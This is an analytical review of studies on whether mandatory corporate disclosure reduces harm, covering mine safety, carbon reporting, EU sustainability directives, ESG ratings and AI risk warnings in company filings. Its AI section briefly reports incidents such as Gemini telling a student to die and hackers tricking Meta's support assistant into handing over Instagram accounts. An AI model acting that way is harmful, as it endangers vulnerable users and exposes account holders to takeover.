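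Political pressure seems to have driven the US cuts. The cuts were larger in states whose senators favoured climate legislation, which suggests that managers were preparing for stricter rules. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the general public. The US facilities and the mines responded by similar amounts, but apparently for different reasons. Tomar also cites earlier studies in which disclosure improved utilities' environmental performance, including Bennear and Olmstead's work on drinking water.

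### Which carbon rules work better

Single-country studies can't show whether a rule worked because of how it was written or where it applied. In *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, Tan, Luo and Su (2026) collected greenhouse gas disclosure rules from 45 countries between 2000 and 2023. Using about 45,500 yearly observations of companies, they found that a mandate reduced emission intensity (emissions relative to a company's size or activity) by 7.5 percent.

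Rules worked better when governments rather than stock exchanges issued them, and when they were mandatory rather than "comply or explain", which lets a company omit the figure if it gives a reason. They also worked better when they specified which emissions to count, when they covered particular industries, and when they dealt only with greenhouse gases rather than ESG topics in general.

These comparisons are useful but weaker evidence than the headline figure, because governments don't choose the wording of their rules at random. A government that writes a strict, specific carbon rule is probably also more likely to tax carbon or threaten to, and Tan and colleagues find that carbon pricing and uncertainty about climate policy alter how well disclosure works. A country that copied the wording without the other policies might see a smaller effect.

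Tan and colleagues also report lower emissions among companies' suppliers and customers, and take this as a sign that companies didn't just shift their emissions to others. But companies usually have to estimate supplier and customer emissions, often from industry averages, so these figures are a poor way to detect such a shift, and plant records are better.

### Where the harm went

US power plants were already reporting their emissions before 2010, including plants too small for the EPA's new program. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) could therefore compare about 2,000 covered and uncovered plants from 2004 to 2018. As with the mines, the information wasn't new, but the program made it much easier to find and compare. Covered plants cut their emission rate (carbon dioxide per unit of electricity) by about 7 percent relative to uncovered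 ones, partly because coal and oil plants changed fuel.

However, the researchers found no reduction across whole companies. At companies that owned both covered and uncovered plants, emission rates at the uncovered plants rose by 25 to 56 percent relative to plants owned by companies with no covered plants. In the journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang again report a 7 percent cut at covered plants and no company-wide reduction.

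This result is worrying for anyone designing a disclosure rule, but it is less certain than the 7 percent cut at covered plants. About 93 percent of the company-level observations come from companies with at least one covered plant, so there are very few others to compare them with. With an adjustment for lasting differences between companies, the plausible range for the company-level change runs from a cut of about 7 percent to an increase of more than 20 percent. The study therefore can't quite exclude a company-level cut as large as the one at the plants. The 25 percent figure for uncovered plants, which is only just statistically significant, includes the same adjustment, while the 56 percent figure does not.

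The study also measured emissions per unit of electricity, not total tons. An uncovered plant has to start reporting if it emits 25,000 tons a year, which limits how much of its emissions a company can shift there. Suppose a company cuts 7 percent from a coal plant that emits a million tons, and lets a small oil plant go from 15,000 tons to 23,000 while producing the same electricity. The small plant's rate rises by about half, but the company still emits 62,000 tons less. The average company in the sample had only one or two uncovered plants. Still, if companies deliberately treated covered and uncovered plants differently, they must have thought publication would hurt them.

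Displacement can also distort the 7 percent estimate, because the plants that got dirtier were part of the comparison group. When Yang and colleagues removed them, the cut at covered plants was still 6.4 percent. A bigger doubt is whether the cut came from gas becoming cheap during these years. Yang and colleagues see no reason why a coal plant just above the reporting threshold should be more likely to switch to gas than one just below it. That is a fair point, but their comparison includes plants of all sizes, and a huge coal plant may respond to cheap gas differently from a small oil-fired one. They also cite a 2013 study by Matisoff, which found that individual states' reporting rules had no real effect on power plants.

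Outside the power industry, displacement looks less serious. Tomar found that cuts were concentrated in industries like cement and glass, where production is hard to move abroad. If companies had been cutting their US figures by shifting work overseas, the cuts would more likely have been concentrated in industries where production is easy to move. Companies also increased their investment, although that effect faded later.

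A company can improve its own harm figure by selling a plant, even if the new owner goes on polluting. Christensen and colleagues found that public companies didn't become more likely to sell their most dangerous mines to private ones. They did become slightly more likely to close them, which removes the danger unless an equally dangerous mine takes over the work. The UK study can't show whether companies sold plants to improve their figures, because it left out plants that changed owners. It also didn't cover plants outside Europe, though it cites other research that found no sign of companies moving emissions between countries.

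The count may also be wrong. In the EU, a company that underreports its emissions needs fewer allowances, so outsiders check the figures. In the US program, facilities certify their own reports and the EPA runs electronic checks. The EPA can impose fines of up to $37,500 a day, but when Tomar was writing it had never taken enforcement action. Yang and colleagues tested the power plants' figures by recalculating emissions from the fuel they burned. With the same adjustments, the cut was 4.2 percent by this method and 5 percent by the plants' own reports. Plants report their fuel use too, so this check isn't fully independent, but it suggests that most of the reported improvement was real.

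The US program may not last. In September 2025, EPA proposed permanently ending the reporting requirement for 46 categories of emitters, and it later extended the deadline for the 2025 figures to 30 October 2026 (EPA 2026, *Extending the Reporting Deadline Under the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Rule for 2025*). The program covered about 8,200 large emitters at the time (Chemnick 2026, *EPA delays greenhouse gas reporting requirement*). Ending a disclosure rule would also be a natural experiment, since emissions should rise again if publicity was holding them down. But in most industries the data needed to detect a rise would disappear with the rule, except for power plants, which also report elsewhere.

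### Is an AI harm more like a tonne of carbon or a mine injury?

The main estimates for mines and carbon lie between about 7 and 13 percent. These are real effects, if modest ones, but both harms were unusually easy to study and to act on. Downar and colleagues point out that for many social and environmental matters, such as good labour practices, there is no accepted way to measure improvement at all, and that greenhouse gases are a relative exception. Failed responses to chatbot users in crisis are a useful test of how far the results carry over:

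| | Tonne of carbon | Serious mine injury | Failed response to a user in crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as one | The same everywhere | Fairly clear, such as a week off work | A judgement about what the user meant and what a good answer was |
| Who could check | Verifiers, using fuel records | Inspectors and the injured miner | Mostly the company, which holds the conversations |
| Records before the rule | Often several years | Several years | Few or none in public |
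| How a company can reduce it | Cleaner fuel, better equipment | Repairs, training, slower work | Better training of the model and better safeguards, with less certain results |

Carbon is the worse comparison because a tonne does the same damage wherever it comes from, and an engineer can calculate emissions from a fuel bill. The harm from a conversation can't be calculated this way. Two failed responses may differ enormously in the harm they do, and the company may never learn what happened to the user afterward.

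A mine injury is a closer analogy to harm from a chatbot, because it happens to an identifiable person and varies in severity. But a mine operator usually knows when a miner has broken a leg, while a chatbot company has to search for its failures, as a hospital does for its errors.

The mine citation may be the closest match in these studies. An outside inspector records violations of a fixed standard, and the researchers divide the count by the hours of inspection. An outside tester could similarly run a set number of simulated crisis conversations with a chatbot and count the failures. The company couldn't lower the result by searching less or by redefining a crisis.

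Fewer citations don't necessarily mean fewer injuries, but Christensen and colleagues had a separate record of injuries and could check whether the mines were safer. There is no comparable public record of which chatbot users came to harm, so a company might get better at the test conversations without anyone knowing whether its users were safer.

Researchers would also have very few companies to study, since there are fewer than 24 frontier developers. The UK study had 24 companies under the rule, and its estimate more than halved between versions. The mine study, by contrast, had more than 2,000 covered mines.

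## Natural experiments on rules that require a broad sustainability report

The mine and carbon rules each required specific figures. In 2014 the European Union passed a much broader law, the Non-Financial Reporting Directive. It required listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees to describe their policies, risks and results on the environment, their workforce, human rights and corruption. This requirement applied to financial years starting in 2017 or later.

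The directive didn't specify which figures to include. A company could choose any national or international reporting framework, and it only had to "comply or explain". According to Ernst, the EU argued for this flexibility on the grounds that companies differ too much for one template and know best which issues matter in their business.

The rules also required little checking of what companies reported. Auditors had to confirm that a company had provided the information, but each country decided whether to require assurance, an independent check of the contents. Only nine mentioned it in their laws, according to de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?* Countries also set their own penalties. Italy's fines ran from €20,000 to €150,000, which is very little for a large company.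 A manufacturer could therefore write at length about its safety culture, omit its injury rate, and risk very little.

### Three studies of the same law

*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) found that the directive led companies to do more on corporate social responsibility (CSR), an older label that overlaps heavily with ESG. Companies started doing more before 2017, perhaps because they wanted something to include in their first required report. The increase was concentrated among companies that had previously reported and done little. Companies also started new CSR initiatives, so the researchers conclude that the increase was more than greenwashing.

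De Villiers and colleagues found no such improvement. They compared environmental and social performance scores from the data company Refinitiv for 358 European and 470 US companies, though their country table lists only 343 European ones. Scores rose in both groups between 2009–2013 and 2018–2020. European companies' environmental scores rose 6.3 points less than US companies' did. Their social scores rose 3.2 points more, but that difference could be due to chance.

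Ernst measured physical quantities instead of ratings, and estimated that the directive cut European companies' greenhouse gas emissions by about 22 percent relative to US companies. A more conventional method gives about 17 percent. Ernst gives 14 percent as the low end, but that figure covers only direct emissions. Waste also fell. But Ernst found no significant fall in total emissions in energy, materials or utilities, the sectors that emit the most.

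| | Fiechter and colleagues | De Villiers and colleagues | Ernst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main outcome | CSR activity, from Refinitiv data | Refinitiv ratings, checked against a second rating company | Emissions, waste and water |
| British companies | Almost a third of the European sample | Left out | Left out |
| Years after the change | From the law's passage in 2014 to the first reporting year | 2018–2020 | 2016–2021 |
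| Result | More activity, mostly at companies that had done little | No clear gain over US companies | Lower emissions overall, but no significant fall in the three dirtiest sectors |

### Did British companies cause the disagreement?

De Villiers and colleagues think the earlier result came from British companies, which were responding to other laws, such as the Modern Slavery Act of 2015. When they add British companies to their own sample, the social improvement becomes statistically significant, though only at the lenient 10 percent level.

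This is weaker support than it seems, because the study's estimate without British companies was already positive. Its margin of error runs from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of nearly 8, so the study can't rule out a social improvement of a useful size. British companies also can't explain the environmental improvement Ernst found, since Ernst left them out too.

The difference in years doesn't explain much of the disagreement either. De Villiers and colleagues left out 2014 to 2017, when Fiechter and colleagues saw activity increase, but any lasting improvement should still have raised scores in 2018–2020. If both studies are right, the early improvement may have faded, or US companies may have caught up. *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility* (Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues, 2022) also found better CSR performance, using data that end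 in 2018.

A more likely explanation is that the studies looked at companies with different amounts of room to change. De Villiers and colleagues kept only companies that Refinitiv had rated every year since 2009. These were mostly large companies that investors had watched for years. The biggest national group was French, and France had introduced a reporting mandate in 2001. Fiechter and colleagues found that the directive mainly affected companies that had done little before, and this sample probably contains few of them.

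### American companies as a comparison

European companies started with much higher environmental scores, averaging 58 in 2013 compared with 32 in the US. By 2020 the European average had risen by 10 points and the American average by almost 17. De Villiers and colleagues report these gains as 17 percent and 52 percent, which exaggerates the gap because the American percentage starts from a lower base. American companies may also have had easier improvements left to make, although the two groups had gained at similar rates from 2009 to 2013, which counts somewhat against this explanation. When the researchers used ratings from a second company, MSCI, the American lead in environmental improvement disappeared. The safest conclusion from their study is that European companies didn't clearly improve more than American ones.

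Horstmann (2025), a master's thesis, also used Refinitiv scores but matched European companies with similar US ones, for a total of 708 companies. It found that European scores rose significantly after the directive. So the result can depend on which companies researchers compare, even when they use the same ratings and the same two regions.

The directive may also have changed the behaviour of some American companies. Ernst found that US companies with a subsidiary in the EU cut their emissions by about 19 percent relative to US companies that operated only at home. If that is correct, and many of the large US companies in de Villiers and colleagues' comparison had European subsidiaries, that comparison would understate the directive's effect. Ernst avoided this problem by comparing European companies only with domestic American ones. But the domestic companies were considerably smaller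 than the multinationals and may have faced less pressure on climate from investors and customers, in which case Ernst's comparison would overstate the effect.

### Is a 22 percent cut believable?

Tonnes of carbon measure harm better than ratings do. Refinitiv's emissions score reflects a company's "commitment to" reducing emissions as well as its performance, so a company might gain points for a pledge. Ernst also used a more flexible method, which uses US companies to predict what each European company would have emitted without the directive and allows companies to react differently to shared shocks such as a change in oil prices.

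Even so, 22 percent is probably much too high. The UK's carbon rule, which required a specific figure, cut emissions by about 8 percent in independently verified data. A law that let companies leave out carbon altogether is unlikely to have worked more than twice as well. Ernst's overall estimate also equals or exceeds the estimate for every sector except health care. It should be somewhere in the middle of the sector estimates, though not necessarily at their exact average, because they were calculated separately.

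Ernst tested the method on 2,017 Japanese and Swiss companies that the directive didn't target, and their emissions also appeared to fall after 2016. Ernst sets this result aside because these companies were already on a different path before 2016, and concludes that a general international trend can't explain the European cuts. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if companies in other rich countries were also cutting emissions more than American ones, something besides the directive may have been responsible. For instance, 2016 was the first year after the Paris climate agreement.

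Some of the emissions figures are also estimates, because the data provider, Trucost, collects what companies publish and estimates the rest with a model. When a company starts publishing, its own figure replaces the estimate, so its emissions can seem to change even if they haven't. Ernst adjusts for the average difference between published and estimated figures, but the difference may vary a lot between companies.

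The sector results raise a similar doubt. Financial companies showed one of the clearest falls in emissions, but the fall was in emissions from their suppliers. The companies' own direct emissions and those from purchased energy didn't clearly change. A bank might have chosen cleaner suppliers, but supplier emissions are usually estimates, so a change in the estimation method could also have lowered the reported figure.

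Even if the cuts in finance were real, they would be small in absolute terms. The average financial company in the sample emitted about 355,000 tonnes a year, and 22 percent of that is 78,000 tonnes. The average energy company emitted 13.6 million tonnes and could match that with a cut of 0.6 percent. Ernst's estimates for energy, materials and utilities are cuts of 8 to 14 percent, but they are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so the study can't establish whether the directive had an effect in those sectors.

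Together, these studies make it plausible that the directive pushed some companies that had done little on social and environmental matters to do more. They don't provide good evidence that it reduced physical harm, especially where the harm was greatest.

### China's broad mandate

In 2008 China required some of its listed companies to publish corporate social responsibility reports, but did not require them to spend money on what they reported. Chen, Hung and Wang (2018) found that these companies became less profitable relative to others, and that industrial wastewater and sulphur dioxide emissions fell in the cities where the mandate affected the most business.

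Like the slower digging at US coal mines, the lower profits suggest that companies changed what they did. A report alone costs too little to noticeably reduce a large company's profits, so these companies were probably spending money on changes. The pollution figures cover whole cities and don't depend on what companies wrote in their reports. But they include factories outside the mandate, so they can't show who cut the pollution, and de Villiers and colleagues consider the causal link unclear.

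It is also unclear why Chinese companies would have responded. Darendeli, Fiechter and colleagues (2022) point out that studies of this kind, including this one, typically assume without demonstrating that outside pressure caused the change. Chinese companies may have taken the mandate as a sign that the government would punish polluters later. If so, an equally vague law could do much less in a country where companies don't expect the government to follow up.

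### The successor, and how much of it is left

The EU responded to the directive's weaknesses with the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive of 2022. It ended "comply or explain", replaced the free choice of framework with detailed EU standards, and made assurance compulsory. It also covered far more companies. Besides listed companies, it applied to any that met two of three thresholds, which the Belgian law firm Eubelius gives as 250 employees, €50 million in turnover and a €25 million balance sheet.

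Most of these companies never had to report. The largest ones started with the 2024 financial year, but in April 2025 a "stop-the-clock" directive postponed reporting for the next group. The 2026 amendments then raised the size threshold. The companies in that second group that are still covered will first report in 2028, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. *Omnibus I is finalised* (2026), by the consultancy Nexio Projects, roughly estimates that 80 percent of the companies previously covered no longer are. Even some companies covered by the older 2014 directive are now exempt, such as a listed company with 700 employees, because the new threshold is 1,000.

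The amendments also removed the planned sector-specific standards and gave companies more rights to withhold information, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*. Ernst had argued for rules tailored to heavy polluters because the general directive seemed to have the least effect in those sectors. The EU has kept common standards, so for the companies it covers, the current law is still much more specific than the 2014 law.

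The closest study of the successor directive's effects is *From Compliance to Execution* (2026), which compares 1,129 listed EU companies with 497 Japanese ones from 2018 to 2024. It found that EU companies' carbon intensity (emissions per dollar of revenue) fell by about 19 percent relative to Japanese companies after 2021, and that the gap grew each year. The reduction was concentrated in companies with a sustainability committee. But the EU only proposed the directive in 2021, and the first companies didn't have to report under it until the 2024 financial year. The study therefore measures, at most, how companies prepared for the directive, along with the effect of a separate EU disclosure rule for investment funds.

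The study also can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the EU's rising carbon price, a limitation noted in the paper. A rerun of the analysis with data ending in 2022, meant to address the energy crisis, still finds a cut of about 12 percent. This doesn't do much to rule out the crisis as a cause, because European gas prices peaked in the summer of 2022.

Measuring revenue in dollars may be an even bigger problem. Between 2020 and 2024 the yen lost almost 30 percent of its value against the dollar, while the euro lost about 5 percent. If the researchers converted revenue at each year's exchange rate, a Japanese company with steady emissions and steady sales in yen would appear about 40 percent more carbon-intensive in 2024 than in 2020, and an equally steady European company only about 6 percent more. That alone would produce a gap roughly as large as the one the study found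 for 2024. Many Japanese companies earn much of their revenue abroad, which would shrink the distortion, but the 19 percent figure is still weak evidence.

So there is still no good estimate of the successor's effects. The 2026 cuts could eventually help provide one, because researchers will be able to compare companies just above the new threshold with those just below it. They will need data from outside the reports, though, since many of the smaller companies will stop publishing them.

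### What breadth and discretion do to a mandate

A broad mandate lets a company choose where to improve. Suppose an AI company has to report on its electricity use, staff diversity, suppliers and product safety. It could fairly easily buy renewable power and improve its recruitment, but fixing how its chatbot responds to users in crisis might delay a product. If a rating agency combines everything into one score, the company's score could rise while the chatbot stays just as dangerous. A mandate that covers a single harm can draw staff away from harms that nobody counts. A broad mandate only helps with this if the company has to publish a figure for each serious harm.

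Letting companies choose what to report weakens most of the ways a published number could change their conduct. US factory managers could compare their emissions with a competitor's because everyone reported the same quantity, but two European companies using different frameworks may report no comparable figures. An investor can't easily tell whether a missing figure is bad news or an ordinary choice of format, and a regulator would struggle to punish a company for an omission the law allowed.

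The 2014 directive was both broad and permissive, so studies of it can't show which of the two weakened it more. Tan and colleagues' comparison of carbon rules suggests that both matter, since narrower rules and stricter ones both worked better. China's experience suggests that some broad mandates can work, at least where companies fear further government action.

Discretion over what to report also makes a law hard to evaluate. Because the directive never required a common set of figures, researchers had to rely on commercial ratings and on emissions data that were partly estimated. Years after companies began reporting, researchers still disagree about whether the directive improved anything.

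## Studies of what companies write in reports and filings

Researchers who can't observe a company's conduct often study its reports instead. In content analysis, they write a codebook (a list of categories with rules for applying them) and use it to sort passages from the reports. Usually a second coder sorts some of the same passages to check that the rules give consistent results. Content analysis shows what companies mention, leave out, and repeat from year to year.

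Content analysis doesn't show what companies do. An AI company may monitor its chatbot closely without reporting it, or write at length about monitoring that no employee carries out. The method is therefore much better at detecting effects on reporting than effects on company behavior. It is more useful when researchers can compare the text with other evidence, such as a record of incidents.

In *Consequences of CSR reporting regulations worldwide* (2023), Haji, Coram and Troshani reviewed over 130 studies of reporting rules. They found no significant change in the quality of reports after the rules took effect, and concluded that reporting was still "ceremonial rather than substantive". But they found growing evidence that the rules had real effects, both good and bad.

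Companies can become safer even when their reports reveal little. The US mine safety table gave investors only information that was already public, but the mines still got safer. Managers who expect scrutiny may fix a problem and leave the report to lawyers who prefer vague wording. So the amount of detail in a report doesn't prove whether a mandate worked.

### Targets that disappeared

A target is easier to check than most of what companies write because it has a date. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used companies' answers to annual questionnaires from CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, to study 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020.

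Of 1,041 companies, 633 (61 percent) reported meeting their targets and 88 (9 percent) missed them. The other 320 (31 percent) kept answering the questionnaire but stopped mentioning the target before its outcome was due. Counting only the companies that reported an outcome raises the success rate from 61 to 88 percent.

Finnair, for example, didn't mention its 2020 climate target in its financial statements when that year arrived, according to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025). It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

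Some companies replaced their vanished targets with more ambitious ones, and on average the companies whose targets disappeared didn't cut emissions significantly less than those that reported success. But where the target was for total emissions, Jiang and colleagues could use the companies' own figures to work out the outcome, and they found that 63 percent would have missed.

Jiang and colleagues found 78 sustainability reports from the 88 companies that missed their targets, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, all at companies that had admitted them. After a failure, there was no significant fall in share prices, environmental ratings or the tone of media coverage, and no significant rise in shareholder proposals. With so few failures, the study could have missed a small penalty. Announcing a target had improved both media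 coverage and environmental ratings.

FedEx and Kraft Heinz were exceptions. After headlines about their missed targets, their shares fell about 4 and 6 percent relative to what the researchers expected, and both received environmental shareholder proposals the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but a manager who noticed them could reasonably conclude that it's safer to say nothing.

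Mandates didn't obviously help. Targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it publicly, or that companies in countries without mandates may be claiming success too easily, since outcomes are self-reported. Either way, a rule that requires an emissions figure but no comparison with earlier targets still lets companies drop a target without accounting for it.

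*Emission Impossible* (Jones, 2026) reports that 84 percent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had disclosed a climate target by 2025. *Corporate net zero targets* (Dietz and Hastreiter, 2026) examines the newest kind of target by comparing companies that had promised net zero emissions, mostly by 2050, with similar companies that hadn't. It found little evidence of large or immediate cuts. Most of its estimates point to some reduction, but they are too imprecise to be sure. Some of the more demanding management practices did improve, but often starting shortly before the company announced its target, so measuring only from the announcement would credit the target with changes that had already begun.

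### Why ratings don't settle the matter

Rating agencies could check companies' reports for investors, but they disagree about which companies are good. MIT Sloan reports that the ESG ratings of five agencies had an average correlation of 0.61, where 1 means perfect agreement.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compares six rating agencies to find out why their ratings disagree. Agencies differ in scope when, for example, one includes lobbying in its rating and another ignores it. They differ in measurement when they rate the same thing using different indicators. For labour practices, one might look at staff turnover and another at lawsuits. They differ in weights when they give labour practices more or less importance in the total. The paper attributes 56 percent of the disagreement to measurement, 38 percent to scope and 6 percent to weights, so an investor can't remove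 much of it by reweighting the agencies' category scores.

They also found a "rater effect", in which a rating agency's overall opinion of a company influences the company's scores in specific categories. A company with a good reputation on climate might get a better safety score than its injury record justifies.

Most ratings also compare a company with its peers, and agencies choose different peers. An online retailer could score well when compared with shops and badly when compared with software companies. Kim, Kim and Lee (2026) estimate in *Peer Groups Matter* that these choices explain 30 percent of the differences between agencies' scores at the industry level.

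*Why is corporate virtue in the eye of the beholder?* found that ESG rating agencies disagree more when companies disclose more, including when a government mandates the disclosure. They also disagree more about outcomes than about policies, which weakens the hope that harm metrics will settle the argument. The problem is probably interpretation, since two agencies can read the same injury rate and disagree about whether it's good for that kind of company. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, points out that credit ratings have a single measurable outcome to predict and ESG ratings don't.

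These problems weaken the studies of the EU's 2014 directive that used Refinitiv scores. When de Villiers and colleagues switched from Refinitiv to MSCI scores, part of their result disappeared, and disagreement between the agencies is enough to explain the change.

### When every company issues the same warning

US-listed companies must tell investors about their material risks. In 2011 the SEC issued guidance on how to do this for cyberattacks, and warnings about them soon became common. Li, No and Wang (2018), in *SEC's cybersecurity disclosure guidance and disclosed cybersecurity risk factors*, found that before the guidance, companies that included a warning were more likely to report an incident later. After the guidance, that relationship was no longer statistically significant.

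Suppose, for example, that 20 of 100 companies will suffer a cyberattack next year. If 30 companies issue a warning and 12 of them suffer an attack, the risk is 40 percent for companies that warn and about 11 percent (8 out of 70) for those that don't. If all 100 companies issue the warning, the risk for companies that warn is 20 percent, the average. Each warning may still be true, but investors can't use it to tell which companies face a higher risk.

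Companies have good reason to write general warnings, which have almost no downside and offer some protection if investors later sue, whereas a specific warning could alarm customers. Li and colleagues found that the length of the warnings was also related to later incidents, so the text was still of some use, although companies can easily copy length too.

In 2018 the SEC told companies that warning about possible cybersecurity incidents wasn't enough, as the law firm Orrick explains in *SEC Commissioners Provide Guidance on Cybersecurity Disclosures After Wave of Record Incidents* (2018). In 2023 it required them to report material incidents within four business days. In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues (2025) want a similar rule for AI. They think the 2023 rule worked because companies now report faster and seem to spend more on the problem, but they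 don't measure the change in spending, which would be an effect beyond reporting.

They collected 7,856 filings about AI that companies made to announce specific events between November 2022 and September 2025, when no such rule applied. Most were about commercial matters such as partnerships and financial results, and few covered safety. A language model classified two-thirds of the filings with usable text as positive in tone. Companies seem to use these filings mainly to share good news.

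### Almost no numbers

For *Disclosure of AI-related impacts, risks, and opportunities* (2025), the nonprofit Partnership on AI examined the formal reports of 25 technology companies and 25 other companies. It found that 84 percent mentioned legal and regulatory risks, 80 percent cybersecurity risks, and 64 percent fairness or bias. Only 32 percent covered effects on workers, and 30 percent covered environmental damage from AI.

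Almost everything companies reported about AI's effects on people and society was qualitative, such as principles, policies and programmes. They often listed bias or inaccuracy as a risk without saying how likely or severe it was, or whether it was getting worse. A reader can't tell from such a report whether a company's product has become safer or is safer than a rival's.

Developers publish some of the numbers in "model cards", documents that describe an individual AI model and often include test results. Partnership on AI found that corporate reports sometimes refer to these documents but don't include their findings. It checked only whether companies covered a topic, not how well, so even the 84 percent figure is weak evidence of quality.

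### Matching AI incidents to warnings

In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of harm their AI systems later caused. They combined three public databases into a list of 9,001 AI incidents since 2016. Most involved no company that files with the SEC. They kept the 1,901 incidents for which at least one responsible company had filed reports both before and after the incident.

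They then sorted incidents and filings into the 24 risk types of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a widely used catalogue. Anthropic's Claude did most of the sorting, and a smaller Claude model repeated part of it. A human checked 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings, and agreement with Claude was 0.92 and 0.89 respectively, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sorting therefore seems reliable, though the human and Claude could have made the same mistakes.

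The researchers compared each incident with the filings in force when it began and with the next regular filing. They also counted a risk as disclosed afterwards if the company reported the incident in a separate filing.

| Risk type disclosed before the incident? | Disclosed afterwards? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 845 | 44.5% |
| No | Yes | 99 | 5.2% |
| Yes | No | 7 | 0.4% |
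| No | No | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had already warned investors about that type of risk. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings did not cover before or after the incident.

That contrast holds more widely. Companies disclosed the risk type for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors, security flaws and false information. They did so for only 2 percent (four of 169) of incidents involving "social system harms", which include disinformation, damage to news and information, and concentration of power.

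The 2 percent figure depends partly on how finely the researchers divided the risks. It rose to 42 percent when they used seven broad categories instead of 24 types. The broad version is too generous, because it counts a company as disclosing damage to the press if it warned that its chatbot might be inaccurate. The figure for system failures was still higher, at 67 percent.

Allmendinger and colleagues attribute the gap to financial materiality, a test based only on what matters to investors. A faulty product can cost its maker money, while damage to public debate usually gives nobody a claim against the company. Their data fit this explanation, since even passages that disclosed a safety failure often named only the company as a victim, through fines or lost revenue. But they didn't observe what any incident cost, so they can't rule out that some companies left out risks that investors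 would have wanted to know about.

Company size may also affect disclosure. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk before only 8 of its 150 incidents, and Apple before 12 of its 72. A harm that would be material to a small company can be too small for a very large one to mention, even though it is just as serious for the person harmed.

### More warnings, little learning

Disclosure has expanded quickly. The share of incidents involving a type of risk that companies never disclosed fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But the share hardly changed for social system harms, and was still 96 percent from 2024 onward.

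The improvement is less impressive than it looks because much of it resembles what happened with cyber warnings. The researchers found 972 cases of a company starting to disclose a type of AI risk. Only 6 percent came within a year of a similar incident at the same company, and 94 percent came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Companies were apparently responding to general alarm about AI rather than to their own failures. In a sample of incidents with an earlier warning, almost half of the warnings were general. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about its Bing chatbot making things up.

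Tesla was more specific. It told investors that its vehicles had been in fatal accidents and that it expected more, and it had disclosed the relevant risk before 93 percent of its incidents. The crashes continued despite these warnings.

Companies also rarely changed their warnings after something went wrong. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to Instagram accounts. Meta had already warned about security flaws in its AI. In its next filing, it reworded that warning but added nothing about this type of risk.

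Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (1 percent) led a company to revise a warning in a way that referred to the incident's technology, product or harm. A fairer rate is 2.7 percent (23 of 845), because in most of the other cases the company had no earlier warning to revise. Companies themselves reported 33 incidents.

A company may change its products even when the warning in its filings stays the same. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Snap added safeguards to its chatbot. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to courts, regulators and the press, and don't claim that the filings caused them.

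The study's incident list also has gaps. The databases rely on media coverage, which favours large, English-speaking companies. The study leaves out companies that weren't filing with the SEC, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet. A missing warning isn't necessarily illegal, since the law requires companies to disclose only material risks.

### What the largest companies acknowledge

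Securities filings are a narrow source because they are written to inform investors. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a wider set of 539 documents, including annual reports, ESG reports and AI policies, from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. OpenAI's language model GPT-5.2 sorted passages into the same 24 risk types. A human reviewer then decided whether each company had acknowledged each risk, meaning that it recognised the risk as real or relevant, even if it described no response.

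It is hard to decide whether a vague sentence acknowledges a risk, and in some pairings humans agreed with each other only moderately. They agreed with the model at least as often as they agreed with each other.

Of the 100 largest companies, 32 percent acknowledged no AI risk. Saeri and colleagues estimate that 62 percent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none. Some of these companies may have little to report, since mining and food companies, for example, use AI but don't build chatbots. But in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to a particular risk, companies failed to acknowledge that risk 77 percent of the time.

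Among companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85 percent (11 of 13) acknowledged discrimination, but only 15 percent (2 of 13) acknowledged misalignment, which means AI systems acting against the goals of their designers or users, or against ethical standards. The 100 largest companies included only these 13 developers, so one more company mentioning misalignment would have raised the 15 percent to 23.

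The choice of documents probably widened this gap. Saeri and colleagues excluded model cards, where a developer would be likely to discuss misalignment in a particular model. They also covered only listed companies, which left out OpenAI and Anthropic. The finding therefore describes what large listed companies tell the public at the corporate level, and doesn't show that their engineers ignore misalignment.

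The study also found no correlation between how many companies acknowledged a risk and how severe 272 AI risk experts judged it to be. The estimate is imprecise and the experts were making forecasts, so this is weak evidence that companies have the wrong priorities. It is better evidence that readers can't infer how serious a risk is from how many companies mention it.

The researchers wanted to link each safeguard that companies described to the risk it was meant to reduce, but could not because companies rarely provided enough detail. Among the 100 largest companies, 71 described a safeguard but only 68 acknowledged any risk, so at least three described a safeguard without acknowledging a risk.

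Both AI studies found that companies almost never mention the concentration of power. Allmendinger and colleagues argue that double materiality, which also covers harm to others, could lead companies to report such harms. But Saeri and colleagues included ESG reports and AI principles, where companies are free to discuss harm to others, and none of the 100 largest companies acknowledged this risk there either. A broader materiality test may therefore change little if companies still decide which harms pass it.

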